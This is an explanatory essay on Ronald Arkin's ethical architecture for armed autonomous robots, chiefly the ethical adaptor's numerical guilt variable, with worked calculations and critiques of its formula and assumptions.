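# Ronald Arkin's ethical adaptor, artificial guilt and responsibility advisor

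## The robot's control system and ethics built into each behavior

Ronald Arkin's ethical architecture is a design for the control software of armed autonomous robots. It is meant to keep a robot's use of force within the Laws of War (the international law that limits how armed conflict is fought, such as the Geneva Conventions) and the rules of engagement (military orders on when and how force may be used in a given mission). Arkin developed it at the Georgia Institute of Technology between 2006 and 2009. The design has four ethical components. The ethical governor, the best known of the four, checks each lethal action before the robot carries it out and blocks the forbidden ones. Ethical behavioral control puts the same limits inside each of the robot's separate behaviors. The ethical adaptor restricts the robot's weapons after they cause harm, and the responsibility advisor tells operators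 and commanders what they are responsible for and records their acceptance.

Arkin has worked at Georgia Tech since 1987 and directs its Mobile Robot Laboratory, according to his own page, *Ronald Craig Arkin*. The US Army Research Office paid for the project. Its final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), describes three years of work on two tasks. The first was a survey of soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the general public, in which 66% of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier. The typical respondent was a Western man in his twenties or thirties, so the survey is a poor guide to opinion at large. The second was to give a robot an artificial "conscience", meaning a set of limits on its actions drawn from the Laws of War and the rules of engagement. Arkin's hypothesis behind both tasks was that "intelligent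 robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can", which Routledge reprints from a 2008 newspaper interview with him. This is a prediction about what robots could eventually do, and *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) bases it on faster processing, more kinds of sensor, and networks that supply more data from more viewpoints than a person could absorb.

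### Behavior-based control

Arkin attached his ethical components to a kind of controller that he had been publishing on since the late 1980s. In behavior-based control, a behavior is a small program that turns one kind of stimulus into one kind of response. Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a set of lecture slides on the architecture, illustrates the idea with an obstacle as the stimulus and stopping as the response. A working robot runs many such programs at once, and they often call for different things, so the controller needs a way to get from many responses to one. Arkin writes the whole process as a single equation:

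ρ = C(G * B(S))

It is easiest to read from the inside out.

- **S** is the list of stimuli that the robot perceives at a given moment. Each stimulus is a pair (p, λ). The first part, p, is the class of thing perceived, such as "enemy combatant". The second, λ, is the strength of the stimulus, which in targeting means the robot's certainty that the thing really belongs to that class.
- **B** is the list of behaviors, β₁ to βₙ. Each behavior βᵢ takes its own stimulus sᵢ and returns a response rᵢ.
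- **G** is a list of gains, one number for each behavior, which fix how much weight its response carries.
- The sign **\*** stands for multiplying each response by its gain.
- **C** is the coordination function, which turns the weighted responses into one.
- **ρ** (rho) is the overt response, the thing the robot actually does.

The choice of C affects which way the robot moves. Suppose a robot has two behaviors. One heads for a goal and returns a movement of one meter per second north. The other avoids a wall and returns one meter per second east. Their gains are 1 and 2, respectively. If C is competitive, the robot follows only the response with the most weight and goes due east. If C is cooperative, it adds the weighted responses, and the robot moves two parts east for every one part north, a heading that neither behavior returned.

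A slower planning layer above the behaviors can select behaviors and replan the mission when something goes wrong. Roboticists call the combination a hybrid deliberative/reactive architecture, where "reactive" refers to the layer of quick stimulus-and-response programs.

### The constraint set and permission-to-fire

All four ethical components depend on a stored list of rules, the constraint set. It holds prohibitions, which specify what the robot must never attack, and obligations, which specify what the mission requires it to attack. Prohibitions come from the Laws of War and the rules of engagement, while obligations come only from the rules of engagement. Each entry has a plain description for human readers, a note of its origin, a switch that makes it active or inactive, and a logical formula for the machine. In one example from Arkin and colleagues, a prohibition protecting cultural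 property applies when the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. The design keeps the Laws of War in long-term memory, where a change needs permission from two key-holders, and keeps a mission's own rules in short-term memory.

From these rules the robot computes permission-to-fire, a true-or-false variable that must be true before any weapon can be released. In words:

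permission-to-fire = (no active prohibition applies) AND (at least one active obligation applies)

So a robot that meets a lawful target must hold its fire unless it has been ordered to attack, even if nothing prohibits the attack. This leaves no attacks that are allowed but optional, which is stricter than the rules for a human soldier, who has plenty of discretion. The operator can reverse the variable in either direction, under conditions that are part of the responsibility advisor.

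The ethical governor applies these rules to the finished overt response. It sits between the controller and the robot's motors and weapons, and is named after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe speeds. If a lethal response fails the check, the governor replaces it with no action or an acceptable alternative, and notifies the planning layer and the operator. If the response passes, the governor searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination likely to destroy the target with the least collateral damage. If even the best combination would do more harm than the target's military necessity justifies, the robot does not fire.

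### Ethics inside the behaviors

Ethical behavioral control is meant to prevent the robot from generating an unlawful attack. With only a governor, the robot can still generate one, and the governor has to catch it. According to Just Security's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, a summary of Arkin's 2009 book, the governor reviews an action after the robot has selected it, whereas ethical behavioral control limits which actions the robot can select. Arkin set out the approach in his 2007 technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*.

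The formal goal is short. Let P_lethal be the set of all lethal responses that the robot can produce, and let P_l-ethical be those among them that the constraint set permits. In an ordinary armed robot the first set is larger than the second, and the surplus, P_l-unethical, is the problem. Arkin's design goal is

P_lethal = P_l-ethical

which is the same as requiring the surplus to be empty. To get there he imposes a rule on single behaviors: whatever stimulus a behavior receives, the response it returns must not belong to P_l-unethical. The rule makes demands only on behaviors that can release a weapon. A program for following a road has no lethal responses to remove.

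For a picture of what such a behavior might look like, Arkin turned to the training of soldiers. Mark Martins, a US Army lawyer, argued in *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces* (1994) that armies were teaching these rules badly. Under what he called the "legislative" model, headquarters writes the rules as a text, much as a parliament writes statutes, and expects soldiers to recall and interpret the text under fire. Martins preferred a "training" model, in which soldiers practice a few simple principles in realistic scenarios until the right reaction comes without consulting anything. He condensed the principles into four rules with the acronym RAMP:

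- **Return fire with aimed fire.** A soldier may always repel a hostile act with necessary force.
- **Anticipate attack.** A soldier may use force first, but only on clear signs of hostile intent.
- **Measure the amount of force**, if time and circumstances permit.
- **Protect with deadly force only human life**, and property that the commander has designated.

The parallel is good up to a point. A governor is close to the legislative model because it looks up a written list each time, and a behavior with built-in limits is close to a drilled reaction. RAMP also has roughly the right form for a behavior-based robot, because each rule ties a type of situation to a type of response. But "clear signs of hostile intent" is very hard to turn into a perceptual class p. Martins could leave it in plain English because he was writing for people who already know what a threatening person looks like.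 The first two rules also rest on a soldier's right of self-defense. Arkin argues for robots partly because a machine does not need to protect itself and can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot, so a robot that copied these two rules unchanged would lose one of its supposed advantages.

Arkin's example of a lethal behavior is "engage enemy target". The stimulus is a candidate target with class p = enemy combatant and certainty λ. The behavior compares λ with a threshold τ (tau), which mission planners set in advance. If λ is below τ, the behavior produces no lethal response. The robot instead uses tactics that could establish whether the target is a combatant, such as moving closer or finding a better angle, and then compares again. The target becomes eligible for attack only when λ reaches τ, and the robot must still obey the constraints and choose proportionate force.

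Suppose, with invented numbers, that τ is 0.95 and the robot sees a figure carrying something long at λ = 0.7. The robot moves closer, the object turns out to be a shovel, λ drops to 0.1, and the robot moves on. A governor working alone would also have prevented the shot, but in the prototype a blocked attack sends the robot back to its mission. A well-designed behavior can respond to uncertainty usefully, in this case by taking a closer look, and this seems to me the best argument for building ethics in at this level.

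The whole sequence depends on λ being accurate. If λ is a well-calibrated probability, a threshold of 0.95 allows up to one mistaken target in twenty among those that barely meet it. If the robot's sensors make λ too high, the true error rate is higher, and nothing in the behavior will reveal it. Arkin and colleagues state that they assume accurate target discrimination, and that in 2012 this was beyond the state of the art in most situations. A further difficulty with p is that a wounded or surrendering soldier still looks like an enemy soldier and may score a high λ, but the Laws of War forbid attacking him. The behavior therefore has to recognize a person's present legal status as well as his uniform.

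### Whether ethical parts make an ethical whole

Arkin grants in the 2007 report that the robot may not obey the rule even if every behavior does. The rule covers each behavior's response rᵢ, but any lethal action comes from the overt response ρ, which the coordination function C produces. He considered competitive coordination the promising case, because if C only picks one response from a list and every response on the list is ethical, the chosen response is ethical too. He left blended responses and behaviors that run in sequence for later study.

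Even the competitive case requires two conditions. The gains must not change a lethal response in a way that matters, for instance by turning a short burst of fire into a long one. Each lethal behavior must also receive every stimulus relevant to the prohibitions. If "engage enemy target" receives the combatant as its stimulus but only the navigation behavior receives the hospital next door, "engage enemy target" can return a response that appears permissible from the stimuli it received.

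Blending the behaviors' outputs is worse. In an invented example, one behavior aims a gun at a lawful target 10 degrees to the right, and another aims it at a lawful target 30 degrees to the right. A cooperative C with equal weights points the gun at 20 degrees, where there is a clinic. No sensible engineer would average two aiming commands, and letting the weapon behaviors compete prevents this failure. A milder version can still occur if a firing behavior picks a safe line of fire while a movement behavior shifts the robot sideways, so that the shot leaves from a spot where the clinic is behind the target.

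Sequences of overt responses raise a different problem, because each response can be faultless on its own. In another invented case, an enemy supply column has to cross two bridges in turn, and destroying either one will stop it. The commander judges that stopping the column would justify at most three civilian deaths. A strike on either bridge will probably kill two. The robot assesses the first bridge, finds two deaths against a limit of three, and fires. It then assesses the second bridge, which has the same rating for military necessity because its loss would also stop the column, and fires again. Each strike was proportionate by its own calculation. Together they kill four civilians, one more than the commander's limit, and the second strike gained nothing because the first had already stopped the column.

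Arkin keeps the governor as a second check even in a robot whose behaviors all follow the rule, because those behaviors can still combine into a response that breaks it. This makes sense for blended responses, since the governor examines the combined response, ρ, after coordination and can catch the gun pointing at the clinic. The governor is also easier to update. Engineers can add a new rule of engagement to a database, whereas ethical behavioral control might require them to redesign and retest several behaviors.

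The governor helps much less with the two bridges. It recomputes its evidence and reevaluates its constraints each time a new response arrives, and the published procedure has no step that adds the expected deaths from one strike to those from the next. Someone could write a constraint that does so, or the planning layer could lower the second bridge's rating once the first has fallen, but the design does not require either. The ethical adaptor does carry its guilt variable from one attack to the next, but that variable rises after unexpected harm, and both strikes went exactly as forecast. The governor also doesn't offer much protection against mistaken identity. It relies on the same perception as the behaviors, so a farmer whom the sensors label a combatant at λ = 0.97 will pass both checks.

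### Whether Arkin built it

Arkin appears not to have implemented ethical behavioral control. He told the Army in 2009 that the project had met all its goals, in a document that includes "behavioral design that incorporates ethical constraints from the onset" among its design recommendations. But the document's three implementation stages cover only the governor, the responsibility advisor and the guilt mechanism. So do its four demonstration videos, two on the governor and one on each of the others. The project's publication list has separate papers on the governor, the adaptor and the responsibility advisor, but none on ethical behavioral control. In 2012 Arkin and colleagues described the governor and the adaptor as the prototypes they had developed for restraining a robot in battle.

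The simulations that Arkin's group ran therefore give no evidence on whether engineers can write lethal behaviors that obey the single-behavior rule, or on what happens when a coordination function combines those behaviors.

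## How the ethical adaptor computes guilt and disables weapons

The ethical adaptor, unlike ethical behavioral control, exists as a working prototype, which Arkin and Ulam presented in *An ethical adaptor* (2009). It responds to mistakes that the rest of the architecture fails to prevent. The governor permits or blocks an attack partly on a forecast of the damage, and that forecast can be wrong, for instance when a bomb kills people whom the robot's sensors missed. After such an attack, the adaptor raises a number called V_guilt. As V_guilt grows, the adaptor switches off the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. Arkin and colleagues deny that the variable's name implies any feeling in the robot.

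The adaptor works at two levels, restriction and reflection. During a mission, it restricts the robot by disabling weapons. After the mission, a review of what went wrong can change the robot's rules and settings for later missions. Changes at either level may only make the robot more restrained. Otherwise, a robot that learns from experience could accept more risk after ten lucky strikes near a village.

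### Why Arkin chose guilt

Arkin took his list of candidates from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Haidt (2003), in *The Moral Emotions*, sorts the emotions that bear on other people's welfare into four families:

- other-condemning: contempt, anger and disgust
- self-conscious: shame, embarrassment and guilt
- other-suffering: compassion
- other-praising: gratitude and elevation (the uplift that people feel on seeing someone act well)

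A robot that has to correct its own conduct needs a self-conscious emotion, one directed at itself. Arkin chose guilt over shame because guilt concerns a particular act, which gives an engineer a specific behavior to change. A driver who hits a cyclist after failing to check a mirror feels guilty about not checking it, and can check it next time. If he feels shame, he judges himself to be a bad person, and Haidt reports that shame makes people want to hide or withdraw. Moral Machines' *guilty robots make it into nyt* (2009) gives the same reason for Arkin's choice and adds that he also considered remorse and compassion.

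Arkin adopted a definition of guilt as "caused by the violation of moral rules and imperatives", particularly when the violation harms others. Haidt presents this as the traditional view, then narrows it because he reads the research as showing that people feel guilt mostly about harm to someone close to them, and that it moves them to apologize and make amends. The traditional view is much easier to program, since the robot already has a written list of rules but no close relationships.

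Arkin and colleagues left out compassion, an obvious candidate for a robot that might kill civilians, because they found few models of it that a programmer could use. They also argue that the Laws of War already contain a good deal of compassion, so a robot that obeys them treats civilians and the wounded compassionately. The public may have preferred sympathy to guilt. In the survey that Arkin reported to the Army, 59% of respondents thought sympathy would benefit a military robot, and 49% thought guilt would. Three quarters opposed giving a robot anger.

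In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hoped to add compassion, empathy, sympathy and remorse later, mainly for robots that look after children and the elderly. His later civilian work also involves moral emotions. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a three-year project on how robots can reconcile ethical frameworks that recommend different actions.

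Arkin's laboratory had long represented emotions as numbers. *Moving Up the Food Chain* describes a six-legged robot modeled on the praying mantis, with one variable each for hunger, fear and sex drive. Orange objects stood for prey and green ones for predators. The robot walked towards prey when its hunger value was high and ignored prey when the value was low. V_guilt is likewise an internal number that changes how the robot responds to a given situation. Unlike the mantis robot's fear, which returned to zero once the predator was out of sight, V_guilt never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor.

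### What makes guilt rise

Criticism of the robot's conduct by its operators or other friendly personnel triggers the ethical adaptor, as does self-assessment, which starts automatically each time the robot fires at a target.

Self-assessment compares two estimates of collateral damage. The governor makes the first before the weapon leaves the robot. The robot makes the second afterwards, from its own sensors, reports by commanders on the ground and any other intelligence it can get. Both cover noncombatant casualties, friendly casualties and structural damage to civilian property. For each type of damage i, guilt rises when

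dᵢ − d̂ᵢ > tᵢ

where dᵢ is the damage that the robot observes, d̂ᵢ is the damage that it forecast, and tᵢ is the margin of error that the designers tolerate. If they set the margin for noncombatant casualties to zero, a single death more than the forecast is enough.

Because of this comparison, whether guilt rises depends on the robot's forecast as well as the number of deaths. With a margin of zero, a strike that kills two civilians triggers guilt if the robot forecast no deaths, but not if it forecast two. Arkin and colleagues intend this because they want guilt to follow only from unintended effects. The governor's proportionality check determines whether two expected deaths are acceptable.

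### From a probability to an amount

Once something has triggered guilt, the adaptor has to compute how much to add. Arkin and Ulam adapted a formula that two psychologists in Leuven, Dirk Smits and Paul De Boeck, had published in 2003. The original predicts whether a given person will feel guilty in a given situation:

logit(P) = a(β − θ)

P is the probability of feeling guilty. The logit of P is the natural logarithm of P / (1 − P), which turns a probability between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value. β is the guilt-inducing power of the situation, θ (theta) is the person's guilt threshold, and a is a weight for the situation. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a is 1 and β is 2. Someone with a threshold of 0 has a logit of 2, which is a probability of about 88%. With a threshold of 2, the logit is 0 and the probability is 50%. With a threshold of 4, the probability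 is about 12%.

Smits and De Boeck built β from components. They asked 270 high school students how guilty they would feel in each of ten situations, along with one question about each component. In *Item response models for self-report data on emotional responses*, Smits (2003) lists the theory's five original components as responsibility, violating a norm, judging oneself badly, worrying about the act, and wanting to put it right. He dropped responsibility before the main study because people barely differed in how they rated it. He dropped negative self-judgment because its ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with those for norm violation across the situations. Of the remaining three, worrying contributed most to guilt and norm violation least.

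Arkin and Ulam kept the right-hand side of the formula and replaced the left:

Guilt = a(β − θ)

The formula now gives an amount of guilt instead of the probability of a reaction. The robot has to decide which weapons to give up based on how serious a mistake was, and a probability would not measure that. The adaptor adds each new amount to a running total, V_guilt. In the robot's version, θ is a threshold that people set for each robot before the mission, and a higher θ makes the robot less sensitive. If β is smaller than θ, the formula gives a negative number, which a working program would have to count as zero because the total may only rise.

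The components of β changed completely. Worry and the wish to make amends have no counterpart in the robot, whose β comes from damage:

β = σ₁β₁ + σ₂β₂ + σ₃β₃ + σ₄β₄ + τ

Each σ (sigma) is a weight between zero and infinity. The last term, τ, comes from operator input. Arkin also uses τ for an unrelated quantity, the target-certainty threshold in "engage enemy target". The four components and their weights in the prototype are as follows.

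| Component | What it measures | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β₁ | Friendly casualties | ∞ |
| β₂ | Noncombatant casualties | 1 |
| β₃ | Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's military necessity allows | 50 |
| β₄ | Damage to civilian structures beyond what the target's military necessity allows | 25 |

Because friendly casualties have infinite weight, any friendly casualty raises guilt to its maximum. Nearly all the guilt from civilian deaths comes from those beyond the number the governor allowed for. If the governor allowed for two deaths and three people die, β₂ is 3 and adds 3 points, while β₃ is 1 and adds 50. A death that the governor allowed for adds one point, and only if something else has already triggered guilt.

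Military necessity affects the calculation in two ways. The importance of the target determines how much damage counts as allowed in β₃ and β₄. The importance of the mission sets a, which is 1 for a mission of low necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. The same mistake therefore adds half as much guilt on a high-necessity mission as on a low-necessity one.

### Disabling the weapons

The adaptor sorts the robot's weapons into classes of similar destructive power and gives each class its own guilt threshold. The most destructive class has the lowest threshold, so the robot loses it first. When V_guilt passes a threshold, the adaptor disables every weapon in that class for the rest of the mission. The robot can still attack, but only with weapons likely to do less harm when a forecast is wrong.

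At the top of the scale is a maximum, which the designer or commander sets. Arkin and colleagues write the final rule as

IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = ∅

P_l-ethical is again the set of permitted lethal responses, and ∅ is the empty set. Once guilt passes the maximum, no lethal response counts as ethical, so the robot cannot get permission-to-fire for any target. The ban lasts until people have completed an after-action review, unless an operator overrides it and takes responsibility for doing so. The robot can stay in the field and do unarmed work such as reconnaissance.

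In his 2007 technical report, Arkin expected guilt to be a yes-or-no variable and did not advocate disabling only some of the weapons. The later, graded version lets the robot finish more missions, because one modest error no longer disables all its weapons. However, a robot that has just misjudged an attack may attack again with its remaining weapons, as happened in the group's simulation.

### The simulated mission

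Arkin's group tested the adaptor in MissionLab, the laboratory's software for specifying and simulating robot missions. In their scenario, an unmanned helicopter patrols between two kill zones, areas where it has orders to attack any enemy combatants it identifies. It carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun, each in its own weapon class. The mission has medium necessity, so a is 0.75, and the maximum guilt is 100.

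In the first kill zone the helicopter finds an enemy unit and drops a guided bomb. It has forecast no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then report that the bomb killed two noncombatants, and the robot's own sensors show a badly damaged civilian building nearby. The adaptor computes

Guilt = 0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 0.75 × 77 = 57.75

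This total is above the threshold for the guided bombs, so the adaptor disables them. It leaves the missiles and the gun available.

Several steps in this sum do not follow from the published formula. It omits θ and τ, which is the same as setting both to zero. If θ had been 20, guilt would have been 42.75. The term 0 × ∞ is undefined in ordinary arithmetic, so the program must treat friendly casualties as a special case.

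The 50-point term matters more. β₃ is supposed to be the number of noncombatant deaths beyond those allowed. The forecast was zero and two people died, which suggests a value of 2. Arkin and colleagues use 1 because they count the error as an underestimate "of a single magnitude". The prototype seems to grade misjudgments in steps, with a low level of casualties counting as one step when the forecast was none. If it had counted deaths, guilt would have been 0.75 × (2 + 100 + 25) = 95.25, and the robot would have come within five points of losing every weapon after its first attack.

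The mission factor also makes a large difference. Using the published weights, the same strike would give these results:

| Military necessity of the mission | a | Guilt from the first strike | Identical strikes needed to pass 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 1 | 77 | 2 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 57.75 | 2 |
| High | 0.5 | 38.5 | 3 |

In the second kill zone, the helicopter attacks with Hellfire missiles because it can no longer use the bombs. The damage is again worse than the forecast. Guilt reaches the maximum, and the adaptor disables all the remaining weapons until an operator overrides it or people review the mission.

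Arkin and colleagues report additional noncombatant casualties from the second strike but give no numbers. Guilt had to rise by at least 42.25 points to go from 57.75 to 100. One more death, scored as a one-step underestimate, would have added only 0.75 × (1 + 50) = 38.25 points, leaving guilt at 96 and the robot still armed. The strike must therefore have involved a larger underestimate, some damage to buildings as well, or at least seven deaths.

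A yes-or-no variable that switched off every weapon would have disarmed the helicopter after the bomb, so the missiles would have killed nobody. The graded adaptor reduced the power of the second attack, but the scenario was not rerun with the bombs still available, so we don't know how many lives that saved.

Arkin presented the work to the Army as a proof of concept, and the scenario is good evidence that the software can convert a damage report into a number and use that number to disable weapons. It doesn't show how a real robot should be set up, because the designers chose the weights and every other figure arbitrarily. Arkin and colleagues call the weights "illustrative placeholders" and do not recommend them for any real mission. They suggest that better values could come from simulations or from a form of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) that they had yet to develop.

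### After-action reflection

Disabling weapons limits the harm a robot can do for the rest of a mission, but it does not correct what caused the harm. A helicopter that returned to service with the same maps, rules and thresholds could bomb the same kind of building again. Arkin assigned that problem to reflection, an after-action review that examines what raised the robot's guilt and changes its settings before its next mission.

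Arkin and colleagues describe one kind of change, adding new prohibitions to the constraint set. If a review of the simulated mission showed that families were living beside the first kill zone, for example, a rule against dropping guided bombs there could be added. The rule that changes may only add restraint would also allow requiring the robot to be more certain of a target before it attacks, withdrawing an obligation to attack, or lowering the guilt thresholds at which weapons switch off. A prohibition could not be removed, even if the robot had obeyed it needlessly.

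Arkin also planned for robots to share these changes, so that a mistake by one would restrict the others before they repeated it. The one-way rule is especially useful here because a mistaken change from a review, if shared with a hundred robots, might make them all hold their fire when they should have attacked, but it would not permit any of them to make an attack that its rules had previously forbidden.

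Arkin and colleagues wrote in their 2012 paper on the adaptor that reflection was part of the design but that they had not yet implemented it. The prototype could disable a robot's weapons during a mission, but any lasting correction depended on the people who reviewed the mission afterwards.

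## Whether the guilt variable works as guilt should

Arkin's case for the guilt variable rests on four premises:

1. An agent may need emotion to be truly ethical.
2. In people, guilt leads to better conduct afterwards.
3. A number in a robot's software can bring about the same improvement without any feeling.
4. A robot with fewer or weaker weapons does less harm.

The adaptor depends heavily on the claim about weapons, which is true only in some circumstances. It does not need the claim that ethics requires emotion.

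### Emotion and better conduct

Arkin supports the need for emotion by citing Allen, Wallach and Smit, writers on machine ethics who contrast the Stoics' distrust of emotion with newer work that treats it as essential to rational behavior. He grants that not everyone agrees, and his own architecture gives a reason for doubt. Its governor blocks unlawful attacks by checking logical formulas and has no emotional component. In 2019 Arkin and colleagues also quoted a review by Cameron, Lindquist and Gray on how feelings matter for moral judgment. The review's subtitle is "No Evidence for Specific Links Between Moral Content and Discrete Emotions", which is awkward for a design that ties one emotion to one kind of event. But if a guilt-like mechanism makes a robot less dangerous, it is worth having even if ethics does not require emotion.

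The claim about people has better support. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, cite an experiment by Ketelaar and Au in which uncooperative players cooperated more after the experimenters induced guilt in them. They were playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. Arkin and colleagues admit that it is less clear how guilt does this. They describe a model in which a guilty person is less inclined to deal with the people he has wronged until he sees a chance to put things right. In that model, the improvement depends on repairing the harm, and the robot has no behavior for doing so.

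People also behave better because they expect to feel guilty. *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2017) suggests that people might obey norms far less if guilt carried no penalty. Arkin's published procedure has no step that estimates how much guilt an attack would add to the robot's total and counts that against the attack. The governor does weigh the damage it forecasts, but damage that the robot forecasts correctly triggers no guilt.

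### A number without a feeling

Arkin and colleagues claim only that the variable changes the robot's behavior, not that the robot feels anything. That is easy to accept, but it is less clear that the variable changes behavior in the same way that guilt does in a person. Smits and De Boeck's theory lists five features of human guilt, and the adaptor partly implements two of them.

| Feature of human guilt | Counterpart in the adaptor |
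| --- | --- |
| Judging oneself responsible | Partial. The robot assesses damage from its own shots, but does not work out whether it, its informants or the enemy caused the error. |
| Judging that one broke a norm | Partial. Two components measure damage beyond what military necessity allows, but the automatic trigger is a wrong forecast. |
| Negative self-evaluation | None. |
| Worrying about the act | None. The robot stores the total but does not return to the event. |
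| Wanting to make amends | None. Disabling a weapon may protect the next civilians, but does nothing for those already hurt. |

The adaptor also loses guilt's focus on a particular act, which was why Arkin preferred guilt to shame. V_guilt is a single running total, so a value of 57.75 doesn't show whether the cause was an old map, a faulty camera or a bad report from the ground. The response is just as general, because the robot gives up a class of weapon everywhere, including places where its forecasts have been accurate. At maximum guilt it gives up all its weapons, which resembles the withdrawal that psychologists associate with shame. Arkin meant the after-action review to trace guilt back to its cause, but his group had not implemented that part.

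Some philosophers and roboticists think that moral emotion requires much more than this. Gomila and Amengual (2012), in *Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents*, distinguish keeping a machine's behavior permissible, for which Arkin's architecture is their example, from building a machine that can take part in moral relations. They argue that moral relations require a motivational component, which would give the machine an orientation towards itself and a basis for appraising events. On this view, an agent can feel guilty about an event only if the event matters to it, and in the calculation Arkin's helicopter performs, two dead civilians are only terms in a sum. Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, would base a robot's morality on values that arise from its own body and have its moral principles develop through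 its interactions with others.

Arkin could accept all of this, because he claims to have restrained a robot, not to have built a moral agent. An army might even prefer a numerical guilt variable to real guilt. A robot that really felt guilt might also be able to suffer, and engineers would find it harder to inspect the principles it had developed for itself than a list of four weights.

Scheutz raises a more practical difficulty in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*. His argument applies to the adaptor, although he cites Arkin and Ulam as earlier advocates of moral abilities in robots and isn't criticizing them. He imagines a robot that follows the rule "in situation S, do A" and is then given a list of forbidden actions. The robot may now do nothing, which can also be wrong. If the programmer forbids inaction too, the robot may face a situation in which every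 option is forbidden. Choosing the option with the highest utility does not help, because that option may not be the one that does the least harm. Scheutz concludes that "simple fixes" to decision-making will not do, and that robots need explicit moral reasoning built deep into their control systems.

The adaptor is open to this objection because it responds to a mistake only by reducing force. β has no term for deaths that the robot could have prevented by firing. If gunmen attacked a refugee convoy that the disarmed helicopter was protecting, self-assessment would add nothing to V_guilt however many refugees died, because the helicopter had not fired.

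### Hard cases for the formula

Arkin and colleagues offered the prototype's weights as placeholders, so the exact values are hardly worth disputing. But several odd results come from the formula's structure and would remain even with better weights.

The prototype halves the guilt for mistakes on high-necessity missions. A commander may have good reason to keep a robot armed on a vital mission, but the designers could have allowed for this by raising the thresholds at which weapons switch off. Within one mission the two methods are equivalent, since halving every score has the same effect as doubling every threshold. But halving the scores also changes the record, so a reviewer who compared V_guilt across missions would think a mistake on a vital mission was half as bad as the same mistake elsewhere.

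The factor a, which accounts for the mission's necessity in the formula, ranges from 0 to 1. As it approaches 0, civilian deaths stop affecting the robot's weapons. Whoever rates the mission can therefore weaken the adaptor without accepting the responsibility that overriding it requires.

Deaths that the robot forecast correctly add nothing to its guilt variable. Arkin and colleagues exclude them because they want guilt only for unintended effects, but their trigger tests whether deaths were unexpected, not whether they were unintended. The doctrine of double effect, one of the principles behind the governor, depends on this difference. It can excuse deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend, as when a pilot bombs a bridge knowing that a family lives beside it. The pilot may feel guilty about that family for years, but the robot's guilt would stay at zero as long as its forecast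 was right. Even if such deaths did count, each would add only 0.75 on a medium-necessity mission, so it would take 134 of them to pass the maximum of 100.

The trigger also favors high forecasts of harm. A robot that forecasts five deaths and causes four gains no guilt, but it would have gained some if it had forecast three. The governor partly limits this by blocking attacks when the forecast damage is too high for the target's importance, though the limit may be generous for a very important target.

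Many small errors can add no guilt, because the formula subtracts the robot's threshold, θ, from each event separately. Suppose that θ is 20 and that ten strikes each kill 15 civilians, one more than the forecast but within what the target's necessity allows. With no criticism from operators, each strike has a β of 15, which is below the threshold, so V_guilt is still zero after all 150 deaths.

A plain sum adds the same penalty for a second misjudgment as for the first, whatever the weights, even though two wrong forecasts in a row are much stronger evidence of a broken sensor than one. The sum also doesn't account for how often the robot has fired, so one mistake in fifty attacks adds as much guilt as one in two.

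A single friendly death disarms the robot, whereas a civilian death adds a finite amount of guilt, and no rescaling of the civilian weights can remove that difference. One defense is that a robot that hits its own side has probably failed to tell friend from enemy, so nobody should trust it with a weapon. The same is true of a robot that shoots a farmer because it mistook him for a fighter, but the formula treats that error like a misjudged blast. Giving infinite weight only to friendly deaths is a strange priority in an architecture meant to make noncombatants safer.

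### Whether weaker weapons do less harm

A weaker weapon may need more shots. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bomb always destroys its target and kills one bystander on average, while a missile kills 0.4 bystanders on average but destroys the target only one time in three. The robot will need about three missiles, which will kill 1.2 bystanders in total.

The governor selects the bomb over the missile when it forecasts that the missile would do more damage or be more likely to fail. If those forecasts are right, disabling the bomb leaves the robot with a worse option. Arkin and colleagues describe the bombs as potentially more effective than the missiles that replaced them.

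The automatic trigger disables weapons only after a forecast has proved wrong, and an error about a large bomb can kill more people than a similar error about a short burst of gunfire. Switching to weaker weapons therefore makes sense if the robot's forecasts are unreliable, but it may do harm if the first mistake was a fluke, and V_guilt does not indicate which is the case. The robot does assess itself after every shot, so it would soon be disarmed if each missile in a series did more damage than expected.

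In response to worries about the parameters, Arkin and colleagues point out that many control systems have about as many, and that theirs can only make the robot less destructive. They think a robot that can "throw down one's arms" after unexpected harm is better than one that cannot. They are probably right in most cases if the alternative is an identical robot with no adaptor, though not in the case of the refugee convoy. But they do not show that graded guilt is better than a simpler rule. Arkin's earlier yes-or-no version could disarm the robot after any unexpected civilian death and leave the next decision to a person. It would need no weights, and a high rating for the mission would not weaken its effect.

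### Moral emotions in Arkin's later robots

Restraint is a poor default for a robot that looks after people. In one of Scheutz's examples, a bedridden patient in severe pain asks a robot for medication. The robot must consult a supervisor first, but the connection is down. If the robot withholds the drug, it follows its rule but leaves the patient suffering.

Arkin's first care project gave moral emotion a different job. Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen, in *Preserving Dignity in Patient Caregiver Relationships Using Moral Emotions and Robots*, described in 2014 a robot to mediate between people with early Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The disease can stiffen the face into a mask, and caregivers may then wrongly take a patient to be cold or apathetic. The robot would convey what the patient felt through movement, distance and speech. To decide how much empathy to express, Arkin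 and colleagues reused the guilt formula:

Empathy = a(β − θ)

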